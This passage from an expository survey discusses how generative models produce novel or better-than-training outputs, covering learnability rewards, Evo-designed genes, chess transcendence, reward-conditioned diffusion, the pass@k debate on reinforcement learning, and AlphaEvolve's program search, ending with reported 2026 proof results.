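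In a survey covering eight subjects, most participants found these images more creative than those of ConceptLab, an earlier method that works by ruling out known subcategories (75% for vehicles and 70.8% for aliens). Participants chose between two sets of three images, so the result shows a preference but not that any vehicle belonged to a new category. The method measures rarity against 5,000 samples from one prompt, so a vehicle that is rare among Kandinsky's samples may be common elsewhere, including in Kandinsky's own training data.

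### Unfamiliar at first, easy to learn

Improbability alone is not enough to identify a good new design, because static is just as improbable. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (Ren, 2026) proposes that a good new image should surprise an observer at first but become familiar after a little practice. The observer is a network that predicts or reconstructs a candidate image, trains on that image for a few steps, and then repeats the task. The basic reward is L₀ − L_T, where L₀ is the observer's error before training and L_T is its error afterwards. The method adjusts the generator's input to raise this reward, and resets the observer before each candidate to remove the effects of training on earlier ones.

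The basic reward can be high for noise, because an error that starts very high can fall a long way and still be high. For images of digits, Ren therefore multiplies the improvement by two factors. One is close to 1 only if L₀ is near a target value, and the other shrinks as L_T grows. The numbers below are invented for illustration and use a target of 0.1.

| Image | Error before | Error after | Improvement | Final reward |
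|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digit | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| New symbol | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.038 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.000 |

On improvement alone, the noise would win. (The last column assumes widths of 0.05 for both factors.)

Ren tested the learnability reward on an observer trained only on MNIST digits. Korean and Greek characters scored higher than digits partly covered in noise, even when the observer's initial error was the same, which suggests that the reward responds to structure. Ren then generated new images with a diffusion model trained on digits and compared the method with simpler ones. Adding noise during generation had little effect, because the diffusion model corrected for it and still produced ordinary digits. Pushing images away from the known digit classes made them unfamiliar, but the observer did not improve on them with practice. Only the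 learnability reward produced images that were both unfamiliar and quickly learned, and they look like coherent strokes from an unknown script. However, the comparison favours Ren's method, because it uses the kind of observer that the method optimizes against.

The results for photographs are less clear. There the generator is Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the observer is CLIP, which can adjust its representation of the prompt slightly to match the picture, within a limit set by a parameter called the rank. Some hand-picked results are striking. The prompt "a photo of a daisy" gave petals that dissolve into ink strokes, and a cheeseburger became a sunset landscape. To check whether ordinary sampling would eventually produce such pictures, Ren drew 1,000 samples that way for each of 20 prompts and used a separate network to measure the distance from each new image to the nearest of them. Only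 images whose subject another model judged still recognizable counted toward the distance.

| Method | Recognizable | Median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, guidance 7.5 | 96% | 0.11 |
| Guidance 1 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Repulsion from reference images, moderate | 73% | 0.38 |
| Repulsion from reference images, strong | 28% | 0.58 |
| Learnability reward, rank 4 | 62% | 0.41 |
| Learnability reward, rank 8 | 27% | 0.53 |
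| Learnability reward, rank 32 | 7% | 0.66 |

By these measures, turning guidance down to 1 beats the learnability reward at rank 4 on both counts. Ren notes that pictures made at guidance 1 are blurry and washed out, and that strong repulsion often gives flat graphic shapes, whereas the new method varies colour, texture and composition. This may well be a real advantage, but the distances don't measure it, and Ren hasn't yet tested whether people find the images creative. At rank 8, almost three quarters of the images lose their subject, so a user would still need a filter.

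Ren also says that the method covers only perceptual value. A picture of the counterweighted garden seat could earn a high reward even if the seat would drop anyone who sat on it. Testing whether the seat works would require building it and having someone sit on it.

### New genes and a laboratory test

Biologists can run a test of that kind. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* (Merchant, King and colleagues, 2025) uses Evo, a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA in bacteria, archaea and the viruses that infect them. In these organisms, genes with related functions often lie next to each other, so a stretch of DNA from around a known gene can serve as the specification *c*, and Evo's continuation of it is the output *x*. The researchers give Evo the DNA usually found near the gene for the protein they want, without describing the protein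 itself, and Evo generates a sequence that might belong there.

The team filtered the proposals by computer and tested tens of them in living bacteria. Antitoxins neutralize toxins that bacteria make themselves, and five of the ten candidates restored growth. Viruses use anti-CRISPR proteins to disable a bacterial defence system, and 17% of the candidates showed measurable activity. Both rates seem high for proteins designed without a known structure or mechanism, although five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The rates apply only to candidates that passed the filters, so they are a poor guide to Evo's raw output.

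Sequence identity, the share of amino acids that match when two proteins are lined up, is a measure of novelty. The four best antitoxins had 21% to 27% identity with their closest natural matches, which is too low to reliably predict that two proteins have the same function. Of the five anti-CRISPR proteins that gave strong protection, two had 58% and 31% identity with known anti-CRISPRs, one had 25% identity with a protein from an unrelated family, and two had no significant match in the databases searched.

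Merchant and colleagues also counted how many natural proteins they would need to assemble each design from fragments. The two designs without a match needed 28 and 31, compared with two to six for natural anti-CRISPRs, so if these designs are recombinations, the pieces are very small.

The researchers asked for anti-CRISPR activity, a known function, and tested for it. Evo produced a new way to achieve it, much as Kekulé's ring was a new way to explain familiar chemical data. In both cases, the test of the answer's value did not depend on how closely it resembled earlier ones.

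Structure-prediction software gave low confidence scores to the two most novel anti-CRISPR proteins, yet both worked. Merchant and colleagues note that design pipelines that filter out low-confidence structures would have discarded many of their working proteins. Wicaksono and Parikesit (2026), in *From prompts to genomes*, argue that evidence from similarity weakens as designs become more novel, so functional tests and safety assessment matter more. They also credit such projects' results to the whole process of generating, filtering and testing rather than to the generator alone.

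Testing is slower than generation. The same team has published SynGenome, a database of more than 120 billion letters of DNA generated by Evo. When they grouped its sequences with the natural ones used as prompts, 19% of the generated sequences fell into mostly artificial groups. These groups may contain new families of working genes, or realistic-looking sequences that do nothing. Merchant and colleagues list generating such nonfunctional sequences among the model's known faults.

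A laboratory test also detects only the function its designers chose. The team screened its anti-CRISPR candidates against a single CRISPR enzyme, so a protein that blocked only a different enzyme, or had some unmeasured useful effect instead, would have counted as a failure.

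## Outputs better than the training examples

A folding chair that is lighter and stronger than every chair in the training data still belongs to an existing category. But to design one, a model has to outdo the people who made its examples, even though its training rewards only imitation.

### Cancelling individual mistakes

Suppose three chess players face the same position. Each finds the right move with probability 0.4 and otherwise makes a blunder neither of the others would make. A model trained on equal numbers of their games learns the average of their move probabilities.

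| Move | Player A | Player B | Player C | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right move | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A's blunder | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B's blunder | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C's blunder | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When the model samples normally, it is right 40% of the time, like the players. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right 57% of the time, and near zero it always picks the most likely move, which is the right one. Lowering the temperature of a model of a single player would make it right less often, because each player's most likely move is a blunder.

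However, the blunders have to differ. If all three players make the same one, its average probability is 0.6, so the most likely move is always wrong. If only two share a blunder, it ties with the right move at 0.4.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out when this effect occurs. Let fᵢ(x|c) be the probability that expert *i* makes move *x* in position *c*, and let R(f) be the average reward of playing according to f. With *k* experts, a perfectly trained model learns

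p(x|c) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(x|c)

Transcendence means that the model's average reward exceeds that of the best expert. Plain sampling can't achieve this, because average reward is linear in the probabilities:

R(p) = (1/k) · Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The main theorem is that the model beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always choosing the most likely move beats the best expert. It assumes unlimited data, a network that can fit any distribution, and experts who face the same positions and contribute equally.

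The experts don't have to be equally good at everything. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and guesses among ten moves in endings, while a second does the reverse. If half the test positions are openings and half are endings, each player is right 55% of the time. Averaging their move probabilities gives the right move a probability of 0.55 and each wrong move 0.05 in every position, so picking the most likely move is always right. A single expert who knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one can be enough.

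### A chess model stronger than its players

To test the theorem, the researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. Three versions were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models received each game as a string of text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

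At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not pass its cap. The researchers also had Stockfish judge the weakest model's moves at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top five | Estimated chance of winning |
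|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

The gain in the chance of winning was uneven. It averaged about two percentage points, which seems small for a jump of some 500 rating points, but it exceeded five in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, so correcting a few moves may save the game.

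Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In common positions, moves varied most in the 1000 data set, less in the 1300 set and least in the 1500 set. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern rests on three data sets. Since both successful models also stopped near 1500, a network this small, playing without a board, may be unable to get much further whatever it learns from.

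According to the paper, removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. Every move in the average comes from a game someone played. The method also reduces variety, as low temperatures generally do.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes to outputs better than the training examples, one of which is cancelling errors, which it calls skill denoising. The experiments use a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "the employer of A is B", with invented names so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. Each simulated expert has correct facts for part of the graph and false ones for the rest. A language model trains on paragraphs that these experts write about the graph.

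In the denoising test, experts knew as little as 20% of the facts, and their errors were independent. A model trained on data from 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

Skill selection works even when most people share a misconception, provided that those who know better write more about the subject. Suppose a joiner is right about joints 90% of the time and about fabrics 50% of the time, while an upholsterer is the reverse. Each averages 70% over an equal mix of questions. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. It beats both experts without a low temperature because each contributes more to the answers on the subject they know better.

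For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that this route requires

average of [r_a(c) − r_b(c)] · [g(a|c) − g(b|c)] > 0

where r_a(c) is expert *a*'s expected reward on question *c* and g(a|c) is that expert's share of the text about it. In other words, being better at a question has to go with writing more about it. In their experiment, experts knew only 1% or 10% of the graph. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model still reached nearly perfect accuracy, and accuracy fell as the experts strayed further from what they knew.

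Skill generalization is harder because no single expert knows the answer. If one expert knows who designed a bridge and another knows where that designer was born, a model might combine the two facts to work out the birthplace of the bridge's designer. The researchers trained a model with one billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts could have written. It learned almost all the single facts but correctly answered only 34% of questions that required knowledge from two experts, compared with 20% for guesses based on simple associations.

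Rephrasing the single facts in different ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, such as the designer's name, raised it to over 60%. According to the paper, writing out the steps turns the problem back into selection, because at least one expert knows each written step.

The models are small, and the simulated errors are independent by design, while real people's errors often aren't. The taxonomy also leaves out "skill discovery", which is probably what most people have in mind when they hope a model will surpass its teachers.

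### Asking for a score that no example has

If each example comes with a score *y*, a model can treat the score as part of the specification and learn p(x|y). A user can then ask for a score higher than any in the data. *Transcendence* mentions that Decision Transformer, a model trained on sequences of actions and their results, surpassed its best training example this way.

In a simple case the request makes sense. Suppose the strength of chairs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each recorded score is the strength plus measurement noise with variance 0.25. If asked for a score of 5, a model that had learned this relation exactly would produce chairs with an average strength of 4, because noise tends to inflate high scores. Only about one chair in 30,000 is that strong. But a real model would have to extend the relation from the few strong chairs it had seen,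 and the relation might not hold beyond them.

In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyse how far such a request can go. They assume a small set of scored examples and a much larger set without scores. A reward model learns from the small set and labels the large one, and a diffusion model then trains on the labelled examples. In the simplest version of the theory, each example has D measurements, but the examples all lie on a flat surface with only d dimensions. The true reward rises steadily in one direction along the surface and may drop sharply for points outside the surface, just as a protein that breaks the rules of biology may stop working.

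If the user requests a reward of *a*, the theorem bounds the shortfall:

a − average true reward ≤ reward error + error on the surface + loss from leaving the surface

The reward error comes from having few scored examples, and it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number. The error on the surface comes from the diffusion model. When the shape of the data is known, this error grows in proportion to *a* while *a* is below *d*, and in proportion to *a*² once *a* exceeds *d*, because the data then hardly cover the region the user asks for. In this bound, the error falls as the sixth root of the number of unscored examples, so halving it takes 64 times as many.

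Once the error grows as a², asking for more eventually lowers the guaranteed average reward. If the total error were 0.01a², for example, a request for 20 would guarantee an average reward of 16, and a request for 50 would guarantee 25. The guarantee would fall back to 16 for a request of 80 and to zero for a request of 100. These are worst-case figures, so actual results could be better.

In a simulation with *d* = 16 and *D* = 64, the true reward at first rose almost in line with the target, then fell. Yuan and colleagues also tested the idea on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a reward that happened to favour colourful natural scenes. As they raised the target from 1 to 16, the predicted reward kept rising, but the gap between it and the true reward widened. Pictures of a cat with a glass of water became more vivid, then deteriorated.

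Later work hasn't removed the problem. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) proves a similar guarantee without a separate reward model, but the bound still depends on how far the request departs from the data. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on some conditions and asked them for combinations of those conditions. When the combination lay outside the training conditions, errors in the learned denoising directions harmed the outputs more than approximations during sampling did. They conjecture that in some such settings no sampling technique can fix this efficiently.

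Engineers who want high-scoring designs from a fixed data set may therefore do better with a model that predicts a design's score than with one that generates a design from a target score. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* that going from a score to a design is an ill-posed problem. Their method instead learns to predict scores from designs and favours designs close to the data. They report the best results so far on Design-Bench, a standard set of these design tasks.

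### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A model can also learn from its own attempts at problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or programming problems, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Models often score much higher afterwards, but researchers disagree about whether they have gained new abilities or have only become more likely to give answers that the base model could already produce.

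Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by allowing many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability *s* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.90 and 0. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

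Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

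A wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number, which could inflate the base models' results, so the team read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved. The curves also crossed on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck. The base model assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Raising a trained model's temperature to restore its randomness did not close the gap. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the whole curve.

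This is partly because a model trained this way can't learn from a problem it never solves. GRPO, described earlier, favours attempts that beat their group's average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a problem therefore contributes nothing if every attempt fails. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 99.2% of the time.

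Cai and colleagues used a teacher to get past this limit. In each of three rounds, they chose about 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, showed it worked solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The limit can therefore move, but this doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the teacher supplied outside information.

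### Long tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain an ability by becoming more reliable at skills it already has. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.3, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. Raising each step to 0.7 gives 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, or about one in six. They trained models only on single operations in four artificial kinds of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the step accuracies, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. Some individual skills got worse during training.

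The argument depends on what counts as an inability. The paper treats the base model's success rate of 0.0024 per attempt as effectively zero, but that rate still gives a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. The trained model does something the base model did rarely, which matters a great deal to a user with time for six attempts and less to one with time for a thousand.

Tool use offers another test, because a model can use the result of one action to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to search for information. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the first, and the base model solved 77. On mathematics without tools, both solved 84. The paper calls the gain on the search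 questions a real expansion of ability, but the trained model gained only five questions that the base model had missed and lost one that it had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences. On four interactive tasks, the trained models beat their base models at every number of attempts tried, yet their individual actions were no better. In matched situations from a programming task, the trained model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose the better next step in 67.3% of cases and went on to complete 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Its advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, when it had only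 a few turns to recover.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained model's individual actions remained plausible under the base model, but its complete successful runs were far more probable under the trained model. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) similarly reports that skills a model rarely used before training stayed rare afterwards, but the set of skills it applied to a given task changed considerably.

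### Where the dispute stands

For problems with a single answer and no tools, the original finding has held up fairly well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports another crossing in a 14-billion-parameter model, with pass@1 rising by 2.1 points and pass@64 falling from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 figures would fit 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens answers where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Cai and colleagues cite other researchers who report that longer and carefully controlled training can also extend that limit.

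The two sides disagree partly about words. In the tilted distribution described earlier, training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. But a language model gives almost any text some probability. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and β = 0.05, the optimum would raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to 99.8%, and few users would care that the base model could already have written it.

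The practical obstacle is finding an answer that the model rarely produces. With eight attempts per pass, training would find a one-in-a-million answer about once in 125,000 passes over the problem. Hints from a teacher and tasks that the model can learn in stages both shorten the search. The experiments are weaker evidence about the largest commercial systems, because they use open models with at most 32 billion parameters and often far fewer.

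## Searching with a generative model and an automatic scorer

A search can leave the model unchanged and save its good answers as material for the next attempt, whereas reinforcement learning updates the model's weights to reflect what worked. The model proposes candidates, a scoring program rates them, and a selection rule keeps the best. The designer writes the scoring program but doesn't have to say what a solution looks like.

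Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives a toy example: how large can N equal circles be if they all have to fit in a square with sides of length 1? A candidate is a list of centres, and its score is the largest radius those centres allow:

r = min(shortest distance from a centre to a wall, ½ · shortest distance between two centres)

For two circles centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), the walls are the tighter limit and the score is 0.25. Moving the centres to (0.293, 0.293) and (0.707, 0.707) raises it to 0.293, the best possible. Any search that raises the score far enough will put the circles on a diagonal, even though the formula has no term for diagonals.

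A scorer works better if it rewards partial progress. In a problem that asks for cylinders that all touch one another, a count of touching pairs doesn't change as two cylinders move closer together, so it gives the search no direction until they meet. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) scored the distances instead, which worked faster and better. Bérczi scrambled the labels of each test case several times and used the worst result, or something close to it, as the score, so that programs couldn't succeed by relying on the labels. Someone testing garden chairs could load each seat at several random points and record the worst outcome.

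### Keeping candidates that differ

Keeping only the highest-scoring outputs can end a search too early. Suppose a good four-legged garden chair scores 80 and the first crude hanging seat scores 30. Refinement might raise the hanging seat's score to 95, but a rule that keeps only the top scorers would discard it before it could be refined.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search doesn't use the score. It keeps an archive of past candidates and rewards a new one for its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours there. The designer chooses the features that define distance. If the feature is weight, *k* is 2 and the archive holds chairs of 4, 5 and 6 kg, then a chair of 5.5 kg has a novelty of 0.5 and one of 12 kg has a novelty of 6.5. The 12 kg chair stays in the archive even if it can't support a person.

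Quality-diversity search uses the score again, but only to compare similar candidates. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, divides the feature space into a grid and keeps the best candidate in each cell. The hanging seat is kept despite its score of 30 because its cell is otherwise empty, while an armchair scoring 75 is discarded if another in its cell scores 80. *Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search* (Hagg, Berns and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a six-legged robot, where the features are the proportions of time that each leg spends on the ground. Dividing each proportion into ten intervals already produces a million cells. A variant, Voronoi-Elites, instead fixes the size of the archive of kept candidates. Once the archive is full, the algorithm repeatedly finds the two most similar members and removes the worse one.

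These methods still require the designer to specify how solutions may differ. An archive sorted by weight and seat height would put a hanging seat and an armchair in the same place if the two matched on both measures.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches among computer programs. Georgiev and colleagues explain it with the problem of connecting 50 points by as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The search runs as follows:

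1. The user supplies a scoring program, a few simple starting programs and usually some written advice. Here the score is the number of lines, less a penalty for triangles and four-line loops.
2. The system selects some of the better programs from its current population.
3. A language model reads them, along with the advice and other feedback, and writes altered versions.
4. The scoring program runs each new version within a fixed time limit and rates what it produces.
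5. The better new programs join the population, and the system returns to step 2.

The scoring program stays fixed throughout, while the rest of the code, which determines how to search for an answer, can change. Bérczi calls the scoring program "immutable mathematics" because changing it would change the question.

An earlier system, FunSearch, used the same basic loop to find new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics and better ways to pack items into bins. Georgiev and colleagues list the main differences between the two systems.

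| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Calls to the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Better models help |
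| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, advice and feedback |
| Measures optimized | One | Several at once if needed |

FunSearch therefore depended more on selection from a huge number of weak proposals, and AlphaEvolve depends more on the quality of each proposal.

### Why programs favour structure

The usual method for the 50-point problem is to start with a random network and add or remove one line at a time. There are 1,225 possible lines, and the best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, uses 175 of them. Specifying which 175 takes about 720 bits, but the network is so regular that a short program can build it.

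When a model writes programs, the probability that it produces an object *x* is

P(x) = Σ p(g|c), summed over all programs g whose output is x

where *c* is the prompt. A regular object often has many short, natural programs that produce it, and their probabilities add up. An irregular network that is merely hard to improve by changing one line may have no short program at all, so the search is less likely to get stuck there. Georgiev and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the method's success, though they don't test it separately.

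If a chair back has eleven evenly spaced slats, moving one slat at a time spoils the spacing, so a scorer that rewards even gaps rejects nearly every small change. When a program draws the slats with a loop, changing one number moves all of them at once.

However, some good solutions have no short description. Calls to a language model are also slow and expensive, so where scoring takes little compute, an ordinary search can do better by trying far more candidates. AlphaEvolve's *search mode* addresses both problems by evolving programs that search for a solution instead of programs that construct one directly. Each program gets a time budget, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can thus lead to millions of quick trials. Each new program starts from the best object so far, so programs that search broadly tend to do well early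 on, and those that make fine adjustments tend to do well later. The result is often a chain of specialized programs that people can't easily interpret, although they can still study the final object.

In *generalizer mode*, the system searches for a program that solves the problem at every size, and scores each candidate over a range of sizes. A program that only stores a good answer for eleven points would fail at twelve, so a program that works at every size has to contain a rule. Georgiev and colleagues found that giving the system solutions only for small sizes led to better rules than giving it more data.

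### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in some. Preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours.

Some of the most interesting results concern Kakeya sets. In this version of the problem, space is a finite grid in which each coordinate takes *p* values, where *p* is a prime, and arithmetic wraps around as on a clock. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. In three dimensions, generalizer mode found a set with at most

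p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. The earlier bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement is only in the small remainder. Two other Google systems completed the work: Deep Think wrote a proof, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

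AlphaEvolve also made small improvements in four and five dimensions. Those proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked them by hand. The four-dimensional construction closely resembles one in a published paper. The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper, but its language model may have been trained on it or related work.

With a Nikodym set, every point in the space lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse with Deep Think. Using it as a starting point, the researchers substituted simpler surfaces and added a random element. The result was better than both AlphaEvolve's construction and the best one previously known, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

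In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve did much better with a hint. For grids whose side *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew a Nikodym set that leaves out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out on the order of q·log q. When the researchers told it that q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how to achieve it, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2), and it eventually matched the known result. For q = 101² = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the sets leave out about 94,000 points without the hint and about a million with it.

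The hint changed the language model's proposals but not how the scorer rated them. It may have led the model to propose more ambitious constructions, or simply made it more likely to reproduce one from its training data. Nobody could confidently give such a hint for an open problem. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve did much better with advice from an expert in the problem, so in practice the designer often does say something about the solution.

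### A weaker model can help

Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive language model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly simple problem about functions, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to get good results, but it still cost much less overall and could beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On the Nikodym problem, however, the cheaper model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

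They also noticed that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker one. They suggest that the weaker model's ideas are worse on average but more varied. Variety can help when selection keeps only the best proposals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong model's proposals average 70 with a standard deviation of 3, and the weak model's average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, a hundred proposals from the strong model have a 4% chance of including at least one above 80, and a hundred from the weak model have a 90% chance. The paper reports the effect but doesn't isolate variety as its cause. A second strong model that tends to produce different proposals from the first might do even better.

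### How far a learned distribution limits the search

Hagg and colleagues found that a generative model can hinder a search for variety. They used smooth two-dimensional shapes whose outlines pass through eight points, so 16 coordinates determine each shape. They trained a variational autoencoder on 512 random shapes. This kind of autoencoder can also generate new images from new codes.

They then ran Voronoi-Elites in two ways, scoring shapes by their symmetry. One search altered the 16 numbers directly, and the other altered the autoencoder's codes, from which the network generated the shapes. Each search produced 32,768 candidates and kept 512, and both used the same network to compare shapes for similarity. Over ten repetitions, searching the 16 numbers gave significantly more diverse shapes, while searching the codes gave more symmetrical ones. Lengthening the code from 8 to 32 numbers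 didn't reverse the result. Retraining the network on the more varied shapes from the first search narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

In another test, the network trained on one basic shape at various sizes and rotations, with some combinations left out. It redrew the missing shapes fairly well when they lay between those it had seen, and worst when they lay beyond them, but it could still tell the unfamiliar shapes apart. Hagg and colleagues therefore recommend using a generative model to measure similarity and generating the candidates some other way where possible. Berns (2022) concludes in *Increasing the Diversity of Deep Generative Models* that the range of what a model can generate "is bound by its training data".

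The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because the 16 numbers could by construction produce every shape in the data and many more. Few designers have such a complete set of numbers. Leg lengths and seat widths, for example, could describe thousands of garden chairs but not the hanging seat. The networks and data were also tiny. The experiment does show that a search can't find a shape its generator can't draw, however good the scorer is.

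AlphaEvolve avoids the most direct form of this limit because its model writes programs, which can produce objects unlike anything in the training data. The learned distribution still limits which programs the model is likely to write, and a good method may be too rare to appear in a few thousand calls. The Nikodym run without hints probably failed for this reason.

### A 2025 judgement and the results of 2026

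Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that current mathematics could already reach but that nobody had taken the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insight. That may still be true of AlphaEvolve, because the major results of 2026 came from other systems, but within about a year it was no longer true of machine discovery in general.

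The newer systems are language models that write proofs. The specification is a statement to prove or disprove, and Lean can act as the scorer. Unlike the scorers described above, Lean doesn't give partial scores for progress toward a complete proof, so the model has to find most of the proof without guidance from the score.

The Riemann Hypothesis is the hardest test so far. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts that Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they seem to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Mint's *Two separate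 maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative ran several independent checkers and certified both the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis.

This is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but it is less clear whose insight the proof contains. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar, simpler statement. Alpöge says that one step of Stepanov's proof fails for whole numbers, that he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he hasn't yet mastered them. The machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long, and no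 readable version exists. Until someone writes one, it will be hard to judge whether the proof contains a new kind of mathematics or an enormous calculation built on an old idea.

### OpenAI's October release

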